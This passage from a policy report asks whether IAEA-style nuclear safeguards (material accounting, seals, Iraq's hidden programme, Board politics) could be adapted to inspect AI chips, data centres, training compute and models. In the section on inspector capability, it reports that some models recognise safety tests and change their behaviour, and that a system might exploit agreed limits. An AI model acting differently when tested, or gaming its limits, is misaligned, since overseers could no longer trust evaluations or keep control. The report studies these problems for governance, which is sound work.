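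The need for such powers is a good reason to start with national law, as Belfield does. Under his proposal, a developer that refused oversight could not assemble enough advanced chips for a frontier training run, so companies would have a strong motive to cooperate. When he wrote, an executive order required American companies to tell the federal government about large training runs, large data centres and big computing jobs for foreign customers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the United States lost the beginnings of an accounting system.

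Computing also crosses borders more easily than uranium. According to the IAEA, a comprehensive agreement applies to nuclear material in a state's territory, under its jurisdiction or in activities it controls anywhere. An American company might train a model for a European customer in a data centre in the Gulf. Three authorities could then claim jurisdiction over the training run, or each could assume that another had recorded it. The IAEA can compare the exporter's and importer's reports of a uranium shipment, but governments would have to create similar paired records for training runs.

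A national authority would also catch only some violations. If a company hid a training run from its government, a competent authority might find it. But if the government helped hide the run, the authority's figures would also be false, and only an outside inspector could discover that.

### Where the United States and China stand

Neither the United States nor China has offered to admit international AI inspectors. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, repeated at the Delhi summit in February 2026 that the United States "totally" rejects global governance of AI. Both countries nevertheless signed the summit's declaration, although the United States had refused to join the statement from the Paris summit a year earlier.

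The declaration refers to voluntary and non-binding frameworks, so it gives no one a right to inspect anything. Brookings sees the American signature as a possible sign that the United States is open to voluntary cooperation. Kratsios's words rule out an AI agency with binding powers for now, but not necessarily a deal between the United States and China alone.

The United States and China have begun to discuss AI directly. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, according to Axios. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke, in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should remain under human control. An incident channel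 could help prevent a misunderstanding during a crisis, but neither government would learn from it what the other's companies were training.

In the United States, outside checks on AI companies are voluntary. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. Each company is also to form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by that date. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, by which time the companies also aim to have had an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

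The dates add some substance to the accord, which had no deadlines when the companies signed it in September. But Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that calls the accord "nonbinding", and Stan notes that it sets no date by which the auditors must finish their work. The companies also hire their own auditors, whereas IAEA inspectors work for an outside body rather than for the plants they inspect.

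Company auditors could still prepare developers for a national authority by getting them used to keeping records that an outsider can check. But the records would have gaps, because Microsoft and Amazon, which own some of the largest data centres, are not among the six companies.

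## What inspectors can count: nuclear material, chips and models

American AI companies have agreed to hire auditors, who will have to decide what to examine. International inspectors would have to make the same decision with less access and less goodwill. The IAEA's inspectors have an advantage because they can weigh the nuclear material they monitor.

### How nuclear accounting works

The IAEA checks a plant's accounts zone by zone, much as an auditor checks a warehouse. The IAEA's glossary of safeguards terms sets out the steps. The state first describes the plant's layout and the form and amount of material that will pass through it, and the IAEA uses this description to draw the zones and choose the measurement points. The operator then keeps a running total for each zone and, usually once a year, measures what is there. Inspectors visit during this stocktake or soon afterwards. Finally,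 the operator, the state and the IAEA each judge whether measurement error could explain any gap between the running total and the stocktake.

The formula for the gap is:

**Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock**

Receipts include any plutonium a reactor produces, and shipments include measured waste. If a zone starts the year with 500 kg, receives 300 kg and ships 250 kg, it should end with 550 kg. If the operator finds only 547 kg, 3 kg is unaccounted for.

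At most reactors, the amount of nuclear material unaccounted for should be zero, because the fuel comes in separate assemblies that inspectors can identify and count. The figure is rarely zero at plants that handle powders, liquids or gases, partly because some material sticks to the equipment. The IAEA expects a measurement uncertainty of about 0.2 per cent at an enrichment plant, 1 per cent at a plant that extracts plutonium from used fuel, and 25 per cent at a waste store.

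Whether a gap matters depends on how much material a bomb needs and how quickly a state could use it. The table combines significant quantities and conversion times from the glossary with detection goals from the IAEA's 2001 edition.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time needed to make metal bomb parts | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium separated from used fuel | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
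| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20 per cent uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Plutonium still in used fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium below 20 per cent uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The quantities allow for losses during manufacture. The conversion times assume that the state has already built the necessary facilities and tested the other parts of the bomb. The IAEA may accept slower detection in a country where it has found no sign of undeclared nuclear activity.

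Some critics think the IAEA sets its significant quantities too high. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats an argument by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be about one-eighth as large, which would make a significant quantity of plutonium 1 kg.

### Why the IAEA also needs seals and cameras

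Suppose a plant extracts 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, with a measurement uncertainty of 1 per cent. It takes stock once a year, when it is almost empty, so errors in measuring the stock hardly matter. The standard error, a measure of the typical chance error, is then 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

If inspectors accept a false alarm in 5 per cent of the years when the state removes nothing, they must set the alarm threshold at a gap of 1.645 standard errors, or about 132 kg. If the state secretly removes 8 kg, enough for a bomb, the chance of an alarm rises from 5 per cent to about 6 per cent. It reaches 95 per cent only if the state removes 3.29 standard errors, which is about 263 kg or 33 significant quantities.

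These figures are close to a real estimate. In 1990 Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated that inspectors at Japan's planned Rokkasho plant could reliably detect a loss only if it exceeded 246 kg a year. Lyman (2005) revisited that calculation in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* and described what had gone wrong at plants already running.

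At a Japanese fuel plant in Tokai, about 69 kg of plutonium was unaccounted for by 1994. The operator believed it was stuck inside the equipment, but the instrument for checking this was uncertain by about 15 per cent, or 10 kg, so even if the operator was right, the IAEA could not rule out the loss of a bomb's worth. The IAEA asked the operator to cut the equipment open, and the operator resisted until a campaign group made the shortfall public. The clean-up cost $100 million and reduced the shortfall to less than 10 kg by late 1996.

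More frequent stocktakes would allow inspectors to detect smaller losses. If the plant in the example took stock every month, it would process about 667 kg between stocktakes. The standard error would fall to under 7 kg, and the smallest reliably detectable loss to about 22 kg. But that is still almost three significant quantities, and a patient state could take less than that each month. Monthly figures also depend partly on estimates of the material inside running equipment.

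Seals and cameras can reveal that someone has moved material, even when the amount is too small to show in the accounts. After measuring a container, inspectors can close it with a seal that has unique markings, or with an electronic one that records each opening. Cameras record the area between visits, and radiation detectors at doorways can sense plutonium passing through. These devices also make it harder to replace missing items with dummies or to borrow material from another plant for the day of the inspection, both of which are on the IAEA's list of concealment methods.

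Inspectors don't have to measure sealed material again if the seal is intact. A broken seal may be the result of theft or an accident, so they have to remeasure to check whether anything is missing. The IAEA therefore treats accounting as fundamental and uses seals and cameras to complement it. None of these methods can reveal material at a site the inspectors don't know about.

### What an AI agency could count

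Ideally, inspectors would count something scarce, visible, hard to copy and closely tied to the danger. Plutonium meets all four conditions, but none of the main candidates in AI does.

| Candidate | Scarce? | Visible? | Hard to copy? | Tied to danger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Yes, for now | On site and partly in trade records | Yes | Loosely |
| Large data centres | Yes | Yes | Yes | Loosely |
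| Total training computation | Yes, for the largest runs | Only through records or meters | Partly, since a small run can learn from a large model | Moderately |
| Model weights | Only while they stay secret | No | No | Closely |
| Measured capability | Only until rivals catch up | Only through tests | No, because it comes with the weights | Most closely |

Chips are easier to count than models, because the weights of a dangerous model fit on a few disks. But a chip count is a worse measure of danger, since even a warehouse full of chips is harmless until someone uses them.

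**Chips**, like fuel assemblies, are separate objects that could be numbered in a register, so the accounts should balance exactly. Ownership is also concentrated. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* reports that Google alone has about a quarter of all the AI computing power sold since 2022.

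Researchers usually express the total stock of AI chips in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, with about 16 million in operation. According to Epoch AI, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so the stock must be much larger now.

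These are unaudited estimates based on company disclosures, analysts' figures and capital spending. They also track who owns the chips, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. An inspector who wanted to know what a developer was training would need the cloud company's customer records as well as a chip register.

A rough calculation suggests how accurate the register would have to be. If an H100 performs 400 trillion useful calculations a second during training, a run of 10²⁶ calculations, the threshold Belfield proposes, would keep about 32,000 of them busy for three months. That is only 0.2 per cent of the 16 million in operation at the end of 2025, but counting chips is easier than measuring plutonium in a liquid. The main difficulty would be finding chips that never entered the register.

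Inspectors could look for them by comparing exporters' trade records with importers', as the IAEA does for uranium. Such comparisons already show discrepancies in AI hardware. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. If each chip cost $40,000, including its share of the server, $3 billion would buy 75,000 chips, enough for two runs of 10²⁶ calculations at once.

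**Data centres** are easier to find because of their size, power supply and heat. According to Epoch AI, the largest one known in July 2026, which Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, had the computing power of about 700,000 H100 chips and a power capacity of 1.1 gigawatts. Epoch AI also found that the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

Operators can hide much of what happens inside such a building, though not the building itself. By the calculation above, a run of 10²⁶ calculations would occupy less than 5 per cent of the New Carlisle site. Inspectors who confirmed only that the site existed would not know whether it was being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions.

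### Measuring computation

Inspectors would have to estimate training computation, as they do plutonium in a liquid, rather than count it item by item like fuel assemblies. They could calculate how much work a data centre's chips could do, estimate how busy the chips had been, and subtract the jobs the owner declared to find how much computation was unaccounted for. At a site as large as New Carlisle, a 5 per cent error in estimating how busy the chips were would equal the work of 35,000 H100s. That could hide a run of 10²⁶ calculations over three months, so an AI agency would also need some equivalent of the IAEA's seals and cameras.

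*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an April 2026 study by Samar Ansari of the University of Chester, sorts 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling AI hardware by how close each is to being ready.

- **Ready now:** cloud companies' billing records, power monitoring, site inspections and export controls. Software can also recognise AI training from a computer cluster's activity, with 95 per cent accuracy in one set of tests, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work.
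- **Ready after some engineering:** a chip register, identity checks on cloud customers, and checks on a chip's location. A location system based on signal delays might cost less than $1 million over several years.
- **In need of research:** tamper-resistant meters that count a chip's calculations, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, and built-in off-switches.
- **Speculative:** chips that start a large training run only after several governments have approved it.

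An international inspectorate would most need the tools that are least ready for use. A national regulator can demand a cloud company's records and prosecute it for lying, but a rival government needs evidence that does not depend on the company's honesty. H100 chips already contain counters that track calculations, but Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, and a chip's owner could probably tamper with them.

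Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough, and he puts the total at six to eight years or more. He estimates that chip manufacturing could become too widespread as early as 2032, or as late as about 2036, for governments to impose such meters. If that happens in 2032, even a programme that started today might finish too late.

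His ratings rest on his own reading of published research, and he acknowledges that secret work may be further along. The delay is still a serious problem for any plan that depends on chip meters. Inspectors could start sooner with records, power data and site visits, but they would have to accept more uncertainty.

Ansari thinks a meter that can be broken would still do its job if, as with an IAEA seal, tampering left evidence. A government with a specialised laboratory could alter a few chips, but altering thousands one by one would be impractical. He worries more that someone could introduce a hidden flaw at the factory, which could affect every chip in a production run.

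Developers could also avoid a computation limit without tampering with the hardware. They might split a training run among several cloud companies so that each part stayed below the reporting threshold. Or they might train a large model, keep it private and use it to teach a smaller one for release. Inspectors could detect this if they found the large training run, but not if they examined only the released model.

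### Counting models

Counting a model's weights directly, though they are what make it dangerous, would not reveal whether someone had copied them. Nuclear accounting works because stolen plutonium is missing from the store. When someone copies weights, the original stays where it was, so the opening and closing stocks still match. The largest models take up terabytes, which may make an illicit copy easier to notice as it leaves a company's network, but after that inspectors would have little chance of finding every copy.

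Counting only the leading developers' models would also miss similar abilities in other models. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model matched the cyber capability that the best closed models had shown six to seven months earlier. An agency that supervised the leading models would therefore give governments some time to prepare, but it could not keep an ability scarce for long.

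Testing what models can do comes closest to measuring the danger itself. It would let an agency ignore a huge but harmless model and focus on a small but dangerous one. But a score on one test may reveal little about what a model can do with better instructions or extra tools.

### The threshold keeps moving

The significant quantity has barely changed in over 40 years. An IAEA bulletin from 1980 lists 8 kg of plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, the same figures as the 2022 glossary. Critics dispute the level, but nobody expects it to need revision every year.

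A fixed compute threshold soon covers many models that are no longer at the frontier, because the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, by Epoch AI's estimate. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold for models with "systemic risk" at 10²⁵ calculations, and some researchers already want to raise it to 10²⁶.

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for any given ability. If the requirement halved every year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ calculations today would take 10²⁵ in a little over three years. The nuclear equivalent would be the significant quantity of plutonium falling from 8 kg to 0.8 kg. Models can also gain ability after training by spending more computation on each answer, which a training threshold does not count.

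Al Ramiah and colleagues propose revising the threshold regularly, but official revisions tend to lag behind the research. A threshold low enough to cover small, dangerous models would also burden many universities and ordinary businesses.

Belfield's plan is less exposed to this problem because he uses the threshold to pick out the largest projects, not to mark where danger begins. An agency could drop the fixed threshold and inspect the ten largest training runs each year. If new dangers usually appear first in the largest models, inspectors would see them early. Others could still reproduce those abilities later in smaller, cheaper models, so the agency would have to test those too.

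### How capable must the inspectors be?

Testing is also difficult because inspectors would have to be about as capable as the model they inspect. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, an April 2026 paper by Tony Rost, considers this the main obstacle to an "IAEA for AI". A test can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, because a model that fails to plan a cyberattack may be unable to do so or may have been asked in the wrong way. Rost adds that some models can recognise a safety test with accuracy approaching 80 per cent and change their behaviour. Measuring plutonium also takes expertise, but plutonium does not behave differently when it is measured. Full access to a model's weights does not solve the problem, because nobody can reliably predict from them what the model will do later.

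Rost offers a partial answer himself. A regulator can order a company to shut down a system without understanding how it works. The US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of AI medical devices specify in advance which changes they may make after approval, and any other change requires a new review. An AI agency could similarly approve the size of a training run, the security around it and the tests to follow. Inspectors would then mostly check whether the developer had kept to the plan, which is much easier than discovering everything the model can do. Rost warns that this approach would stop working if the system learned to exploit the agreed limits.

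An agency could also put the burden of proof on developers and withhold approval from any model its inspectors could not assess. Inspectors might use other AI models to help with the tests, but they would then need good reason to trust those models.

Rost's evidence does not show that better inspectors would fail. He rated six existing arrangements by himself and presents the patterns as hypotheses. The British AI Security Institute, his main example of testers struggling to keep up, also had no legal power to demand access to a model or delay its release. Inspectors with those powers could question developers, study training records and repeat tests under different conditions. They still could not certify that a model had no dangerous abilities, so an agency would have to decide how much doubt to accept before allowing the model's release.

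## Iraq and the search for undeclared programmes

Accounting for uranium, or for chips, can only confirm that a declared stock is still where it should be. A government can cheat by leaving things out of its declaration, as Iraq did in the 1980s with most of a nuclear weapons programme. Iraq had ratified the NPT in 1969 and accepted comprehensive safeguards, and IAEA inspectors visited twice a year and found nothing wrong.

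### What inspectors saw before 1991

The inspectors went to the Tuwaitha Nuclear Research Centre, outside Baghdad, where Iraq had declared two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. These took up little more than a quarter of the site, according to Leslie Thorne, who led one of the teams that went to Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War (*IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, 1992).

Iraq ran part of its secret programme at sites the IAEA did not know about. At Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, it had a plant for enriching uranium with calutrons, which use huge magnets to separate isotopes. It was planning a duplicate plant elsewhere.

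Other work went on at Tuwaitha itself, some of it inside a reactor that the inspectors visited. The IAEA's *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (1991) describes a scheme to make several kilograms of uranium fuel, irradiate it in that reactor and extract the plutonium. Iraq obtained only six grams of plutonium, less than a thousandth of a significant quantity. But it had made the fuel in secret, so nothing was missing from the declared stock to alert the inspectors.

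### Why nobody looked further

The rules did not confine inspectors to declared material. When governments negotiated the template for comprehensive agreements in the early 1970s, South Africa proposed such a limit, but the others rejected it because a state could cheat by declaring less. Trevor Findlay, a University of Melbourne scholar who has written a book on the Iraqi case, describes the episode in Pursuit's *Fixing the blind spot in nuclear inspections* (2022).

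In practice, the inspectors behaved as though South Africa had won. *Transforming IAEA Safeguards Culture* (Findlay, 2021) quotes Rudolf Rometsch, the first head of the safeguards department, who recalled that the negotiations led to "a sort of dogma for field work" that ruled out looking for secret activities. Laura Rockwood, later a senior legal adviser at the agency, was surprised when she joined in 1985 to find that even its lawyers thought safeguards applied only to what states had declared.

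John Carlson, who used to run Australia's safeguards office, gives some reasons why the IAEA concentrated on declared plants in his review of Findlay's book for the Australian Institute of International Affairs. The agency's workload was growing fast, it lacked techniques for finding hidden plants, and it doubted that states would accept anything resembling a police force. Its staff also expected a secret programme to depend on material from declared plants, so they thought watching those plants would be enough. They were wrong about Iraq. According to Thorne, it had nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported. Some came from Brazil, Niger and Portugal, and Iraq had produced the rest as a by-product of making phosphate fertiliser.

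Inspectors were also not allowed to use outside information in their official judgements, whether from newspapers, campaign groups or intelligence agencies. The press had reported that Iraq was smuggling nuclear goods, Saddam Hussein had spoken publicly of his nuclear ambitions, and Israel had bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. None of this led the IAEA to look harder at Iraq. Governments with more information often kept quiet to protect their sources.

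Findlay puts much of the blame on the agency's culture, the shared habits and assumptions of its staff and the officials they dealt with. Inspectors got little training, and the engineers among them were more comfortable measuring uranium than speculating about what a state might be hiding. He admits that nobody involved can fully explain how the habit arose. His own evidence suggests that politics was a major cause, since governments nominated the inspectors, disliked intrusion and withheld intelligence. Culture does help to explain why the staff gave up their formal power to request special inspections, which could have taken them beyond the declared sites. They came to regard such requests as too sensitive.

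### How the programme came to light

Resolution 687, which the Security Council adopted on 3 April 1991, set the terms of the ceasefire after the Gulf War. Iraq had to declare everything it could use to make nuclear weapons, and the IAEA had to inspect these items and remove them or render them harmless. Inspectors could also visit undeclared sites that a UN commission chose. Iraq replied on 18 April that it had nothing to declare.

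The first team arrived in May. At Tuwaitha, which had been wrecked by bombing, it found stripped buildings, signs of burned records, and rubble that someone had apparently scattered to hide traces of earlier work. Tarmiya was more revealing. Iraq said that the plant there made transformers, but its electricity supply was far too big for that.

The next clues came from government intelligence. Reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha just after the team had left. Veterans of the Manhattan Project's calutron programme studied pictures of Tarmiya, and it became clear that the discs were calutron magnets. A second team followed the magnets to a military camp, where guards kept the inspectors out for three days while the equipment disappeared. When the team arrived unannounced at another camp, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving through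 the back. Two colleagues drove after it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with equipment.

Iraq admitted to the enrichment programme on 7 July, and the Board found Iraq in non-compliance on 18 July. In September another tip led inspectors to two buildings in central Baghdad, where they seized documents about the design of the bomb. Iraqi officials then kept the inspectors in the car park for days in front of international television cameras.

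Even these inspections missed a crash programme, started in 1990, to build a bomb from the highly enriched uranium in Iraq's reactor fuel, which was under IAEA safeguards. In 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, defected, Iraq admitted to the programme and handed over a large store of papers that it had hidden for four years. At the time of the programme, IAEA inspectors visited only every six months, so Iraq might have had time to remove the fuel before anyone noticed.

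### The reforms

The IAEA now looks for traces of nuclear work as well as for the material itself. Processing uranium or plutonium releases microscopic particles that settle on walls and equipment and are very hard to remove completely. In environmental sampling, inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, and laboratories measure the isotopes in the particles. If a plant has declared only uranium enriched to 5 per cent and a particle is far more enriched, the operator has to explain it. The explanation may be innocent, since second-hand equipment can carry particles from somewhere else. Sampling can detect work done years earlier, but only if inspectors get into the right building.

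To decide which building to inspect, the IAEA can now use sources that it could not officially use before 1991. It keeps a database of open-source information, buys satellite images and accepts intelligence from states.

The Additional Protocol, which states have been able to sign since 1997, widened what they declare and where inspectors may go. According to NTI (2021), an American non-profit that works on nuclear security, the protocol covers every part of the fuel cycle, from uranium mines to waste sites, and all buildings on a nuclear site. States also report research that involves no nuclear material, and the manufacture and export of sensitive equipment such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors normally give 24 hours' notice, but may give as little as two hours for a building on a site they are already visiting. A state may keep commercial secrets out of view during the visit.

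An Additional Protocol would have given inspectors access to the three quarters of Tuwaitha that they could not otherwise visit. Tarmiya would have been harder to inspect, because Iraq had not declared it as a nuclear site. The IAEA can ask to take environmental samples at an undeclared site, but it needs a reason to choose that site.

The agency also began to assess each state as a whole instead of judging each facility separately, and to check whether the state's declaration was complete as well as correct. Analysts work out how a particular country could get material for a bomb, what signs each route would leave, and how inspectors might spot them. Carlson notes that this takes far more judgement than measuring a stock of plutonium. It also gives governments more to argue about, and Findlay mentions attacks on the approach.

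By June 2026, 140 states had both a comprehensive agreement and a Protocol in force, according to the Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna's *IAEA6月理事会(議題5(c) 2025年保障措置実施報告(SIR))ステートメント* (2026). IAEA figures for June 2025 include six other states with Protocols, the five nuclear-weapon states and India, which would bring the total to 146. A Protocol does not by itself establish that all of a state's nuclear material is in peaceful use, and in June 2026 the IAEA was still evaluating this for 63 of the states with both agreements, according to the European Union.

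Several important states have no Additional Protocol in force, including Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea. Algeria signed one in 2018 but had not brought it into force by the end of 2024, according to the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols*. Iran applied its Protocol for some years without ratifying it, then told the IAEA that it would stop on 23 February 2021, as ABC 17 News reports. Because joining is voluntary, states that want to hide nuclear activities can stay out.

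### The inspections of 2002–03

The IAEA soon had to determine whether Saddam Hussein was rebuilding Iraq's nuclear programme, as the United States and Britain said he was. Inspectors had been out of the country since 1998. They returned on 27 November 2002 under Resolution 1441, which gave them the right to go anywhere and interview anyone in private.

Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's Director General, told the Security Council in January 2003 that a few more months should be enough to provide "credible assurance" that Iraq had no nuclear weapons programme, if Iraq cooperated (UN News, *IAEA chief*, 2003). In February he said that intrusive inspections could establish whether a state had such a programme even without its full cooperation (UN News, *IAEA chief sees no proof of illegal nuclear activity*, 2003).

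ElBaradei gave his fullest account on 7 March 2003, in a statement the IAEA published as *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*. By then the agency had carried out 218 inspections at 141 sites, including 21 it had not inspected before. Inspectors had sampled air, water, soil and plants, driven radiation detectors over 2,000 kilometres in three weeks, and checked buildings that satellite images showed to be new or rebuilt. They had found "no evidence or plausible indication of the revival of a nuclear weapons programme".

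He also reviewed the main allegations. Iraq had tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which some governments thought it wanted for centrifuges. The inspectors traced the design through purchase records, committee minutes and samples, and concluded that Iraq was almost certainly copying a rocket. Several states had supplied documents that appeared to show Niger selling uranium to Iraq. The IAEA compared their format, contents and signatures with genuine letters from Niger's government and found the documents were forgeries.

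US Vice-President Dick Cheney said on television on 16 March that ElBaradei was wrong. The inspectors left Iraq the next day, according to UN News' *IAEA should return to Iraq as soon as possible, Security Council told*, and the invasion began on 20 March. The Iraq Survey Group, which the United States and its allies sent to search the country afterwards, reported in 2004 that Iraq had not restarted its nuclear programme after 1991.

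ElBaradei was right, but in unusually favourable conditions. His staff had studied Iraq's programme since 1991 and knew its scientists, and sanctions had weakened its industry. Resolution 1441 also gave the inspectors more power than any Additional Protocol does, and an army was gathering at Iraq's border. The case is good evidence that inspectors with such powers can detect the absence of a programme, but much weaker evidence of what they could do in a country that has not lost a war or made enemies on the Security Council.

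### Finding a hidden data centre

An AI agency would have one advantage over the IAEA in looking for secret sites. Tarmiya stood out because calutrons use enormous amounts of electricity. Centrifuges need much less, and a centrifuge plant that could make material for a bomb might fit in an ordinary industrial building. Large-scale AI training, like Tarmiya, needs a lot of electricity. At the New Carlisle data centre's ratio of power to computing capacity, the 32,000 H100 chips needed for a three-month run of 10²⁶ calculations would draw about 50 megawatts. Nearly all of that turns into heat, so the building would also need a lot of cooling equipment, much of it outdoors where a satellite could photograph it.

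Fifty megawatts is a lot of power for a warehouse but normal for heavy industry. A single large electric steel furnace can use as much, so a government could hide the chips in a steelworks, or on a military base with its own generators. It would struggle to disguise a 1.1-gigawatt site like New Carlisle. Measuring power and heat would therefore work best for finding the largest projects. Thermal and radar images might help inspectors estimate what a data centre is doing, but Krawec lists this as a subject for further research.

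Chip purchases would also leave a trail. At $40,000 each, 32,000 chips would cost about $1.3 billion, and an order of that size involves sellers, shippers and customs officers. Smugglers have moved chips on this scale, but the mismatch in the Malaysian and Chinese trade figures suggests that smuggling leaves discrepancies in the records. A country that makes its own chips would leave no purchase trail, just as Iraq's fertiliser plants produced uranium that no foreign seller could report. China would be in that position to the extent that it relies on Huawei's chips.

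People may be the best source of information. A frontier training run needs skilled staff, who change jobs, discuss their work with each other and sometimes object to what their employer is doing. Hussein Kamel's defection led inspectors to papers that they had not found in four years of searching. But a whistleblower would take a much greater risk in a secret government project than in a private company, and nobody might come forward for long periods.

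None of these signs would reveal a small project. A team adapting a stolen model for cyberattacks might need only a few machines, and so might researchers looking for a more efficient way to train new models.

### Finding hidden work in a declared data centre

For AI, the reactor at Tuwaitha may be a more worrying precedent than Tarmiya. A company or government with a large declared data centre would not need to build a secret one. It could secretly train a new model on some of the chips it had declared for other work. The chip register would not show this, and the electricity bill probably would not either.

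Environmental sampling let the IAEA investigate past work at a declared site, but AI has no comparable method. A training run leaves records and a model, but the operator can delete the records and copy the model and move it elsewhere. Inspectors who arrived a month after the run might find the same chips in use for legitimate work.

Inspectors would therefore need evidence recorded during the run. Secure meters on the chips would provide it, but Ansari estimates they are at least six years from wide use. Until then, inspectors could compare the operator's job records with its power use and network traffic, interview staff separately, and rerun random parts of declared jobs to see whether they give the recorded results. A determined operator could falsify some of these records, though keeping all of them consistent would be harder.

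An AI agency could easily repeat the IAEA's early mistake. If its staff spent their first ten years checking chip registers, they might come to see that as the whole job. Its founders could reduce the risk by telling inspectors from the start to look for undeclared work, hiring some people with investigative experience, and letting them use outside information. Findlay's research suggests that a written mandate would not be enough, since the IAEA's agreements already covered all nuclear material.

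### Who would supply the intelligence

In 1991 the inspectors depended heavily on governments with reconnaissance satellites and spies, above all the United States, which wanted Iraq exposed and had little to lose by helping. The United States and China are the countries best able to find secret AI projects, but theirs are also the projects other states would most want to check. Each might report the other's secret projects but would be unlikely to volunteer its own. Each would also hesitate to share its best evidence, because it could lose a source by revealing how it knew about a data centre.

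An international AI agency would need its own information. It could buy satellite images and build the kind of open-source database that Krawec proposes. Electricity companies, chipmakers and cloud providers have the kind of information about AI development that only governments had about Iraq's nuclear programme, though the agency would usually need a national law to make them share it.

An international AI agency would also need experts who could tell when a tip was false. A government might invent a secret training run to embarrass a rival, to justify breaking an agreement, or to get inspectors into a competitor's data centre. The IAEA exposed the Niger forgeries because it could obtain genuine letters and had people who knew what to compare. It could follow up a tip about Tarmiya or a Baghdad office only because the Security Council had given it the right to go there. Without a similar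 right, an AI agency might receive a clear photograph of a suspicious cooling plant but be unable to inspect the building.

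## Who decides: the Board of Governors and the Director General

IAEA inspectors report what they find, but the 35 governments on the Board of Governors decide whether the findings amount to a breach. The outcome can therefore depend on which governments sit on the Board and how freely the Director General can report the findings to them.

### How states get a seat

Each year the outgoing Board designates 13 members of the next one. It starts with the ten states it considers "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", including uranium production. It then adds the most advanced state from any of the Statute's eight regions that has none of the ten.

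The General Conference elects the other 22 members for two-year terms. Latin America gets five of these seats, Africa and Western Europe get four each, and Eastern Europe gets three. The Middle East and South Asia share two, the Far East gets one, and South-East Asia and the Pacific share one. The last two seats move between regions in Africa, Asia and the Pacific. An elected member cannot stand again immediately, and the states in each region usually agree beforehand whose turn it is.

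The list of designated Board members changes little. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026), a history based on the IAEA's archives, shows that all ten states that held seats for their technology in 1957 held designated seats again in 1973, along with West Germany and Italy. In 1969 even the United States spoke of "11 de facto permanent members".

Governments have never agreed on how to measure "most advanced". In 1988 a working group tried six ways of sharing out seats, including by population, nuclear power, uranium production and financial contributions, and concluded that no single measure was enough. An expert group in the 1990s largely agreed on which criteria mattered but not on how much weight to give each.

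Developing countries objected to the arrangement before the IAEA existed. In 1956 India's delegate warned that a few industrial countries would dominate the Board and produce "a colonial situation". The Board has grown since then, but more slowly than the membership.

| Year | Designated seats | Elected seats | Total | IAEA members | Members with a seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 13 | 10 | 23 | 60 | 38% |
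| 1963 | 13 | 12 | 25 | 75 | 33% |
| 1973 | 12 | 22 | 34 | 103 | 33% |
| 2026 | 13 | 22 | 35 | 182 | 19% |
| 2026, with the 1999 amendment | 18 | 25 | 43 | 182 | 24% |

The General Conference approved enlarging the Board to 43 seats in 1999, after 22 years of negotiation, but the amendment has still not taken effect. Two thirds of the members must accept it. By 2025 only 68 had done so, when 120 were needed, and the target, which can rise as new members join, is now 122. Mayhew puts the average at fewer than two new acceptances a year, and at that rate the amendment would not take effect for more than 25 years. In an IAEA leaflet, Grossi has urged governments to hurry.

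The amendment also requires a list that assigns every member to a region. The Board and the General Conference must each approve the list by 90 per cent of the votes. Arab states had insisted on conditions of this kind because they did not want Israel in the Middle East and South Asia group. Mayhew asked several governments whether a draft list existed. Some said the subject was too sensitive for a draft to exist, and others said there were several.

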